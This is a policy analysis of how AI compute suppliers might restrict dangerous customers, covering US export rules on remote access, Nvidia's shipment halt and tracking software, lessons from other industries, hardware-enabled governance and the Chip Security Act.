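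Cloud companies in the region had fewer options. Aolani, based in Singapore, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of the bankers financing the project stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance might drop the deal, according to two of the newspaper's sources. An executive at another cloud provider complained that companies had no guidance on how to apply for a licence, although the 90 days had already begun.

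This confusion may explain why Nvidia stopped shipping altogether. If a supplier doesn't know what evidence will satisfy BIS, it can avoid a violation by refusing everyone, including customers the government would have approved. Vague criteria in a private safety norm could have the opposite effect, because a supplier that faced no penalty for serving the wrong customer would be tempted to sell whenever it was in doubt.

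### Evidence of smuggling

Renting and smuggling are different ways to get around a ban on buying chips. A Chinese company that rented an H100 in Malaysia before November 2026 did not move the chip and may have acted legally. A smuggler brings the chip to a prohibited user, usually through a company in a third country that claims to be the final buyer.

The best-known suspected case of chip diversion is Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that the Justice Department is investigating. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies and came under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so Nvidia now needs a licence to ship controlled goods to it, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts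 AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. If investigators confirm the suspicions, Megaspeed will have diverted controlled chips even though Nvidia had strong legal reasons to check it.

Trade figures are weaker evidence of smuggling. After Washington tightened its controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review suspects that some of those chips went on to China, but attributes most of the increase to the rental business, which could produce the same figures without any smuggling. The memory in some of Huawei's accelerators is more direct evidence, since Epoch AI believes that part of it entered China in breach of US controls. The number of complete accelerators smuggled into China is much less certain.

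The new rule gives sellers a reason to ask more questions, but a smuggler can answer them with forged papers. Governments can also look for the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a data centre has imported 10,000 GPUs but uses enough power for only 2,000, inspectors have a reason to investigate. Some governance designs would go further and have each chip help to prove its location.

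### How the pledges and the rule compare

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute suppliers covered | Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Nvidia, Google and SpaceXAI | Sellers and holders of the chips outside the United States |
| What they have to do | Test and protect their own models, share information | Set up controls, audits and board oversight for their own models | Check customers' customers, and get a licence or refuse |
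| First results | Public evidence for about half of the promises by the end of 2024 | First deadline 93 days after signing | Reported halt of shipments after a week |
| Main ways around it | Don't sign, or sign and do little | Don't sign, or sign and do little | Hidden owners, smuggling, data centres in the United States |
| Penalty | None | None | Export restrictions and penalties under export law |

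Nvidia responded much faster to the rule than to either pledge, but the government was slow to write it. Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and took four more years to deal clearly with rentals. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation, and the November rule formally removed most of it. An unenforced regulation does little more than a pledge, and may do less if companies delay their own plans while waiting for it.

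Suppliers could in principle agree on a norm in a few months. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed on terms for sharing safety information, and the White House accord fits on one page. But the accord was probably quick to write partly because it calls for things that many of the companies already do or could easily arrange. A promise to give up customers like ByteDance would have taken longer, and Nvidia might not have signed it.

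The rule applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, including neoclouds and server makers that no White House pledge has included. However, it covers only one kind of customer. The pledges cover a wider range of dangers, such as biological weapons and models that hack other systems, but apply only to the companies that signed them.

Evasion also works differently under a pledge than under the rule. A signatory to a pledge can do less than it promised, and outsiders may never find out. Under the rule, customers have the stronger reason to cheat, because they want the chips and have to deceive a supplier that could face penalties for serving them. But the supplier still earns money from the sale, so it has reason to accept a plausible story. The clause about data centres that decline to answer reduces this temptation, since a supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking. Suppliers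 could adopt the same clause in a private norm and treat a customer's silence as grounds for refusal.

### Refusing a customer for safety's sake

Nvidia's halt suggests that a supplier can cut off entire countries within days, get its manufacturing partners to cooperate and survive the lost sales, at least during a shortage. Suppliers would need these abilities to carry out a safety norm. But Nvidia acted because US law required a licence. Huang opposes such restrictions, so the company is very unlikely to have chosen this policy on its own.

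The rule also treats customers differently based on their nationality, not on how dangerous their work is. A Chinese company that tests its models carefully needs a licence to rent 758 H100s in Singapore, but an American developer that does no testing doesn't. To apply a safety norm, suppliers would have to judge how a customer trains, tests and protects its models. They have much less practice at this than at checking ownership records, and a wrong judgement would be harder to defend.

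Neither pledge required a supplier to turn away a paying customer because the customer's AI was unsafe, and Nvidia's halt was not such a refusal either. A convincing example would be a cloud company that had chips available and could legally rent them out, but refused because the customer rejected a safety test. Cloud companies do close accounts that violate their terms of service, as Heim and colleagues observed in 2024, but closing an account for fraud or hacking is weak evidence that a company would give up a $200 million training contract. Suppliers could also refuse customers over safety in private. A salesperson might quote a high price or claim that no chips were free, and the customer would have little reason to announce that a supplier considered it dangerous. Other suppliers would then not learn of the refusal, and the customer could take the same order to one of them.

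## What happened when other concentrated industries tried?

Companies that make DNA to order have agreed to check customers and refuse dangerous orders. Compute suppliers have not publicly made a similar agreement. Card networks, nuclear operators, chemical companies and memory-chip makers have also tried to hold rivals or customers to a common rule. The nuclear operators seem to have done best, with support from insurers and a regulator. The memory-chip makers kept an illegal agreement going for four years without such support, because it was profitable.

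### Gene synthesis: checks without penalties

A gene synthesis company builds DNA from a sequence a customer sends. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Three years later, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common screening protocol. Together they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (ATUM).

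Members compare the complete sequence of every order with a database of regulated pathogens, according to Bionity, a news site that carried the same announcement. They also screen the customer. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen, but EBRC notes that the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards. Members that break the protocol aren't fined. The US government's guidance, which recommends much the same checks, is also voluntary, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

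The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, and AEI says it has a majority of world capacity. That could be anywhere from 51% to more than the original 80%, but a customer refused by members needs only one outside company to fill the order. Outsiders that skip the checks also have lower costs. In a hypothetical $200 order, if a specialist spends an hour checking a suspicious match and that hour costs $60, the check costs 30% of the revenue. Screening is a lighter burden in cloud computing, where orders are far larger.

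Outside researchers have tested the screening by ordering disguised pieces of dangerous viruses. Most of the companies they tested, including members of the consortium, shipped the DNA. These tests show that a skilled customer can get through, but they don't measure how many less skilled customers the screening stops. Companies also have no agreed way to measure their own accuracy. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype test that a consortium working group developed, and explains that biological risks are wide-ranging and ambiguously defined. Without a common test, a member could screen badly for years while believing it was following the protocol.

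DNA synthesis is the closest case to a know-your-customer norm among cloud companies. In both, a few large suppliers question customers who could go elsewhere or split an order among several companies. But a DNA company sees the whole sequence before it ships anything, while a cloud company sees only chip-hours and has to guess what the customer is making. Order size gives cloud companies an advantage, because a run on 32,000 H100s needs a supplier with a very large data centre, whereas any small DNA company can make a dangerous fragment.

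### Payment cards: rules passed down by contract

In 2004 the card networks Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data, and its twelve main requirements include encrypting card numbers before sending them over a public network. The five networks founded a council in 2006 to maintain the standard, but each network enforces it separately.

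Visa deals with most shops through the banks that handle their card payments. Visa has a contract with the bank, and the bank has one with the shop. Large shops need a yearly security assessment, while small ones usually fill in a questionnaire. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, Visa can charge the bank, which then recovers the money from the shop. The bank can also stop handling the shop's card payments, which few shops could survive. Courts can enforce these contracts, but not a promise among rivals to refuse a customer.

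Even so, many merchants let their security lapse between assessments. Verizon, whose staff carry out such assessments, reported that 55% of the organisations it examined met every requirement in 2016 but only 28% in 2019, though missing a single control counted as failure. Passing didn't guarantee safety either. Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, passed an assessment in 2008, the same year that thieves stole data on about 130 million cards from it. Visa maintained that no company had been fully compliant at the time of a breach. That may be true, but investigators can nearly always find a lapse after a break-in, so it doesn't show how many thefts the standard prevented.

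Nvidia could copy this arrangement by requiring neoclouds to check their customers, but the card networks have two advantages that Nvidia lacks. They handle payments every day and can cut off a merchant at any time, while Nvidia can only threaten to withhold future chips. Card theft is also easier to trace. When customers report fraudulent purchases, their banks can look for a shop where all of them recently used their cards. Nvidia has no similar way to find a neocloud that rents chips to a dangerous developer.

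Banks and card networks also have money at stake when security fails, because banks usually refund victims of card fraud. But a neocloud may never pay for most of the harm a customer causes.

### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year because they believed one company's accident could ruin them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the self-regulation that followed as surprisingly successful.

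INPO has 22 members, including every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States, according to its own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. It had 27 members according to an earlier version of the chapter, in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

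The institute's inspections work roughly like this:

1. Members help write standards that often go beyond federal rules.
2. A team that includes staff from other operators visits a plant and assesses it against those standards.
3. INPO gives the operator a written report and an overall score. The operator has to address each area for improvement, and INPO verifies that it did.
4. If the operator doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the operator's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board.
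5. INPO can suspend a member that still refuses to act.

Members can also compare their performance with the rest of the industry on a shared platform, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. So executives know when their plants are falling behind.

Insurers and the NRC back INPO, so suspension threatens an operator with more than losing a seat at meetings. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer that operators belong to, and the results affect premiums. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules and the operator doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

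Slides published by the think tank CSIS say that some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives then gave it more power. The slides also say that pressure from INPO can lead to new leadership at an operator or to a shutdown.

The median US nuclear plant can now supply more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. However, INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because every operator is a member and the NRC regulates the same plants. The industry has also struggled to meet its goal of halving the number of consequential events compared with 2021.

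Safety also saves nuclear operators money more directly than it would a cloud company. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. But of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one takes part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. The older operators joined INPO just after an accident that threatened their whole business, an experience the startups haven't had.

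The large cloud companies could inspect each other in a similar way, but they compete much harder than the nuclear operators did. King and Lenox point out that government regulation reduced competition among operators. An operator could therefore show its mistakes to a visiting engineer without much fear of losing customers. A Google engineer inspecting an Amazon data centre would learn things that Google could use to win business. A new company also needs a licence to sell nuclear power, whereas in the United States any company with enough money can buy accelerators and rent them out.

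The organisations also deal with government differently. INPO avoids lobbying for nuclear power so that its judgements stay credible. The American Petroleum Institute promoted voluntary safety practices for oil companies and for years opposed a federal rule that would have required safety management systems, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it.

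### Chemicals: codes without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident hurt every company. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

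Every member of the association had to join, but companies graded their own compliance with the codes once a year and no outsider checked it. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

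King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using emissions that 3,606 plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much each plant would normally emit for its size and line of business, and compared that with what it reported.

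Members tended to be large, well known and dirtier than similar companies. They also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their part of the industry. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than 2.

The difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relied on companies that joined or left after 1990, which provided little data. The study is therefore better evidence that membership didn't reduce emissions than that it increased them. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. The association could still claim progress that its members would probably have made anyway.

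A later study with more years of data was less favorable. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants. A second method put the figure at 0.66, still a worthwhile improvement. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

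The association made outside audits mandatory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. An auditor who checks that a company has a procedure for reducing waste may do little good if the procedure doesn't say how much to reduce.

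Like Responsible Care, the White House accord of 2026 relies on companies' own controls and has no penalties. An agreement among suppliers could be stricter, because a rule to check every customer above 10²⁶ FLOP is easier to verify than a promise to keep reducing waste. It would also involve far fewer companies. But suppliers would have worse data than the chemical industry, whose plants must report their emissions publicly. No law requires cloud companies to publish how much compute each customer uses.

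### Memory chips: an agreement that paid

Ten makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, coordinated their prices from July 1998 to June 2002. The European Commission's *Commission fines DRAM producers € 331 million for price cartel* (2010) describes a network of secret contacts, mostly between pairs of companies, who shared information about their price quotes to large computer makers. Ten companies can form 45 possible pairs, so a firm that lied to one competitor risked contradicting what it had told another.

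These contacts probably helped the companies keep to the agreement as well as set prices. If a large computer maker claimed that Micron had offered a lower price, Samsung could check with Micron before starting a price war. The contacts also made real discounts harder to hide.

Leniency for informers gave the cartel's members a reason to betray each other. The European Commission waives the fine for the first company to reveal a cartel and only reduces it for others that help later, so a member that suspects a competitor is about to confess has a strong reason to confess first. According to the German broadcaster DW, Micron set off the investigation by coming forward in 2002. Five other companies applied for leniency between December 2003 and February 2006. Micron paid nothing, while Samsung paid €146 million. Samsung's fine works out at about €202 million before reductions of 18% for cooperating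 and 10% for settling.

Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and Micron are also the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators. The cartel shows that they can coordinate for years without a court to enforce the agreement. But they did so to raise their profits, whereas following a safety norm would mean giving up sales. They also have good reason to be wary of any new agreement with one another. If suppliers jointly refused customers and suspected that this broke competition law, one of them might report the others in exchange for leniency.

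One advantage a safety norm has over a cartel is that its members can publish the rule. Customers, journalists and employees can then complain when a supplier breaks it. The DRAM makers had to hide their agreement, so they could rely only on each other to notice a breach.

### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the five cases with AI compute. The entries on harm, visibility and outside supply are rough judgements.

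| Case | Parties | Who bears the harm | Visibility of breaches | Outside supply | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis | 5 at first, 23 by 2022 | Mostly the public | Low | Companies outside the consortium | Voluntary guidance |
| Payment cards | 5 networks and many banks and merchants | Largely banks and merchants | Fairly high after a theft | Few alternatives for merchants | Courts enforce the contracts |
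| Nuclear power | 22 operators | The public and all operators | High, through inspections | None without a licence | Strong, through the NRC |
| Chemicals | 130 companies in 1990, 160 in 1996 | Mostly neighbours for pollution; also the company for accidents | Emissions public, compliance self-graded | Many non-members | None for the codes |
| Memory chips | 10 companies | The other members lose profits | Fairly high, through secret contacts | Limited | None; authorities fined the members |
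| AI compute | 4 large cloud companies and dozens of neoclouds; 1 to 3 companies at some other layers | Mostly the public | Low | Neoclouds and chips already installed | None for a private norm |

The number of parties only partly explains how well coordination worked. Ten memory-chip makers kept a secret agreement for four years, and 22 nuclear operators accept inspections by each other, while five gene synthesis companies with 80% of the market created a protocol that skilled customers can get around. Small numbers probably still help, since Responsible Care, which had the most companies directly promising each other to behave well, left the most room for a member to do nothing.

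The agreements held better when breaking them cost the members money. A memory-chip maker that undercut the others risked a price war, and a nuclear operator that ignores INPO risks higher premiums and an NRC inspection. This fits the models of repeated games. The chemical companies' experience with accidents and pollution also supports this. Compute suppliers are more like the gene synthesis companies, since both would bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous customer.

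Detecting bad behaviour isn't enough if nobody acts on it. Researchers could use public data to identify members of Responsible Care that polluted more than similar companies, yet the association expelled none of them. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially. The later results on certification suggest that impartial checks do little without such pressure. Among compute suppliers, an auditor's report would matter more if an insurer, a large customer or a government were ready to act on it.

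Three of the five schemes began after an event that frightened the whole industry: a reactor accident, a gas leak and a newspaper's purchase of smallpox DNA. INPO opened within a year of Three Mile Island, but the US chemical industry took five years to adopt Responsible Care after Bhopal. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed some AI developers but put less pressure on compute suppliers, since customer checks would not have stopped it. Suppliers would be much more embarrassed if an unknown company rented thousands of chips and caused serious harm.

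## Which governance designs have been proposed?

Five designs for restraint among compute suppliers differ mainly in who sets the rule and what happens to a supplier that ignores it. Cloud companies could adopt a code of conduct, or Nvidia could write conditions into its contracts. Engineers could build checks into the chips. The US government could broker an agreement, and the countries where suppliers are based could form a club.

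To compare the designs, suppose an American developer's AI model breaks into the computer systems of several hospitals. No law requires the developer to let an outside auditor investigate, and it refuses to. Soon afterwards, it asks to rent 30,000 more H100s for a year. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold of 10²⁶. At $2.35 an hour each, renting them out would bring in about $618 million.

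### A code of conduct for cloud companies

Nobody seems to have published a complete voluntary code, but most of the parts exist. Egan and Heim designed the customer check, and Heim and colleagues worked out what cloud companies can record and verify, both with a government regulator in mind. Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. A voluntary code would keep the procedures and drop the regulator:

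1. The members agree on a threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and on how to convert chip-hours into FLOP.
2. Each member runs the same know-your-customer check on anyone whose order passes the threshold. It also asks about serious incidents and whether an outside auditor has investigated them.
3. Members report large customers' totals to a clearing house, which looks for split orders.
4. Each member decides for itself whether to serve the customer, because a joint refusal could be an illegal boycott.
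5. Each member publishes how many large orders it checked and how many it refused.

The code would need to include every cloud company that could supply 30,000 chips to a new customer, which means several neoclouds as well as the hyperscalers. It would also need members in many countries, since Heim and colleagues expect AI work to move to wherever oversight is weakest. An industry code may have an advantage over American law abroad. The paper warns that oversight could make it harder for US cloud companies to sell to foreign governments, and suggests that privacy-preserving standards led by industry could help build trust.

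Members would stay to protect their reputations and because the others might abandon their own checks if one left. Neither reason is very strong when $618 million is at stake.

In the hospital case, Amazon would learn of the refused audit by asking or from the news, and could turn the order down. Google and Microsoft might separately do the same. The developer would then probably try CoreWeave, which could fill the order with less than 4% of its chips and would not have to ask about audits unless it had signed.

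If Google broke the code and sold the chips, Amazon might not find out for months, because the clearing house notifies only a customer's current suppliers and Amazon would no longer be one. Once Amazon found out, it could criticise Google publicly or relax its own checks, but it couldn't make Google take the chips back. Supporters can reply that a code needs no new law and would give legislators a tested procedure to adopt later.

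### Conditions that Nvidia passes down

Suleyman wanted the US government to impose minimum standards on buyers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could do this itself through its contracts. It would publish a condition, for instance that a developer that refuses an audit after a serious incident may not rent more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Cloud companies would accept the condition when they bought chips and include it in their contracts with customers, and customers that sublet compute would have to include it in theirs. Nvidia would inspect the cloud companies' records and stop supplying any company that broke the condition.

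Only Nvidia and its buyers have to take part, so rivals don't need to trust each other. A neocloud would comply because it wants more chips. Suppose the developer pays 20 cents an hour more per chip than the next customer, so that breaking the rule earns the neocloud an extra $53 million a year. If Nvidia then cancels an order for 30,000 newer chips that would each have made a profit of 50 cents an hour, the neocloud loses $131 million a year. The threat would deter the neocloud in this example, but it wouldn't deter one that had no plans to expand.

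Nvidia adopted a condition of this type on 30 November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's free software for verifying the identity and location of its chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there. It has asked neoclouds to guarantee that restricted companies won't use the chips remotely, according to a CNBC report cited in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

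The consequences for a neocloud that refuses are less clear. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud companies must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia's products and has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approved for chips. The new condition helps neoclouds satisfy a law, unlike the customer approval that some of them had reportedly resisted in the summer.

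Nvidia was also under heavy pressure. The export rule on remote access was less than two weeks old, and Huang was about to testify before Congress. Nvidia's conditions cover where chips are and which restricted companies use them, so they are weak evidence that Nvidia would voluntarily accept a safety rule.

The conditions would not affect the hospital case, because they cover only neoclouds outside the United States. Under a broader safety condition, CoreWeave would have to ask about the audit and refuse the developer, and Nvidia could withhold CoreWeave's next chips if it didn't. But nobody in the chain could punish Nvidia for selling directly to the developer. If the developer were OpenAI, Nvidia would have a strong reason to sell, since it guarantees OpenAI's lease in Ohio.

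The developer could also rent TPUs from Google. Nvidia and Google could close this gap by setting the same condition, but arranging that together would be a horizontal agreement, with all its legal risks.

### Checks built into the chip

How well a contract's conditions work depends on how much the seller knows about where its chips are and how they are being used. Some researchers want the hardware to provide this information, and some proposals would also have it enforce the conditions.

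Location verification is the simplest version. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and no signal can travel faster. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be near Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than this limit allows. However, a slow network can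 make an honest customer's chip look further away than it is, and a thief who extracts the chip's secret key could reply from an ordinary computer in Malaysia.

The chip proves its identity through attestation. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that should exist nowhere else. The signature can also cover a fingerprint of the chip's software, so the server can detect tampering. Combined with confidential computing, attestation might also confirm that a customer ran a certain safety test.

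Some designs go further by limiting how chips can be used. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers propose a secure module on each AI chip that could restrict the chip's use unless its owner holds a valid licence. They say many chips already contain much of the necessary technology, though it would need to be more secure. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a licence that permits a set amount of computation. An H100 running at 40% utilisation would use up a licence for 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days.

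Kulp and colleagues also describe chips that can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Such chips would be useful in small clusters but hard to combine into a cluster large enough for a frontier training run. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield wrote in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that no such chips existed at the time.

A licence gives a great deal of power to whoever issues it. The same article suggests dividing that power with cryptography, so that a risky training run starts only if several parties approve it. Unlocking a nuclear weapon similarly requires more than one authorised person. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and colleagues, proposes putting a second processor next to the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would check the accelerator's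 work against agreed rules, which the parties could update later.

These limits depend on the amount of compute, so they miss dangerous models that need little of it. Heim and colleagues mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The 30,000 H100s in the hospital case could perform 10²³ operations in about 2.3 hours. A limit low enough to cover such a model would also cover a huge number of harmless ones.

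Neither a location check nor an attestation would help much in the hospital case. The chips would be where they were supposed to be, running approved software, and no chip can detect that its owner has refused an audit. A licensing body could ask about the audit, though, and refuse to issue licences for the 30,000 new chips. Suppose five suppliers each held a key and three had to sign every licence. If one supplier sold the chips anyway, the developer would receive hardware it couldn't use. Only usage limits could stop the developer after the sale, and only if every new chip had them. The developer could still use its older chips, and once it had the new ones, it would have plenty of time to try to break the lock.

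### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects any built-in control that could disable a chip remotely without the owner's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA's chips run in medical scanners and systems that track aircraft, and the company argues that a hidden switch would be "a gift to hackers". It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

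The company's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and security researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Licences for accelerators would also rely on a central secret, although the comparison is imperfect because a licence need not reveal any data. Attackers could do enormous damage by stealing the key that signs the licences or by disabling the office that issues them. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but also makes it easier for an attacker to block renewals.

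These objections are much weaker against location checks, which don't switch anything off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks could compromise the systems that chips run in. Any added software can contain flaws, but Nvidia now requires some customers to accept that risk.

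Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, is a small program on the customer's servers. According to World Journal, it collects information about the chips and servers and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, but it contains no GPS tracker or remote off switch. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) described it as an option for customers who wanted to track their own chips. A year later, Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds abroad.

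The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 2% of the number Nvidia made in 2025 alone. A smuggler would presumably remove the program or cut its connection. Nvidia could treat missing reports as a warning, but only if it had a complete list of the chips that should be reporting and followed up when one stopped.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

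In June, the bill's House sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to report on possible security mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. Sellers wouldn't necessarily have to track each chip, because the text also accepts regular inspections at the customer's site, and statements by a US company that it still controls all its chips and can account for them.

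The bill's supporters and critics disagree about kill switches. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, states in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids them. The June text says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability. The section also does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks or to apply the rules to chips in the United States.

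By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate's defence bill already contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version. Both chambers still had to pass that version. Eastland adds that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible before Nvidia announced its own requirement.

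If the final law keeps the June timetable, companies may not face binding requirements until the end of 2027. Violators would then face penalties under export-control legislation, so a supplier couldn't leave the scheme as it could leave a private agreement. But the law wouldn't affect the developer in the hospital case, whose chips never leave the country.

### An agreement convened by the government

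Suppliers that want to refuse a customer together need protection from antitrust lawsuits. Congress created one form of it in section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The President, or an agency acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
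2. The agency invites companies to meetings chaired by an official. It notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, and keeps a full transcript.
3. The companies and the agency draft the agreement.
4. The agency certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The agreement lasts for up to five years, and officials can renew it.

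If a refused customer sues, a participant can defend itself by proving that it followed the approved agreement. The defence fails if the customer shows that the participant acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law, but it is still much stronger than an argument based on public safety alone. It applies only to US law, so ASML and SK Hynix could still face a case in Europe.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2020, about five months after President Trump declared a national emergency, it completed an agreement that let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. That agreement was meant to increase supply, whereas suppliers of compute would be coordinating to withhold it. They would also have to explain why each company couldn't refuse to sell by itself, and their best answer is that the plan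 would fail if even one company kept selling.

The hospital case might qualify, because the law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Officials could tell all the participants about the incident at a supervised meeting. Nvidia, CoreWeave and the large cloud companies could then refuse the developer together, if the agreement covered such refusals.

But section 708 does not penalise a participant that sells anyway. Google could leave the agreement and rent out the chips. It would need no antitrust defence because it would be acting alone. The others could keep refusing with little legal risk, but the developer would already have its chips. Companies would stay in mainly because of their relationship with the government, which is also a large customer.

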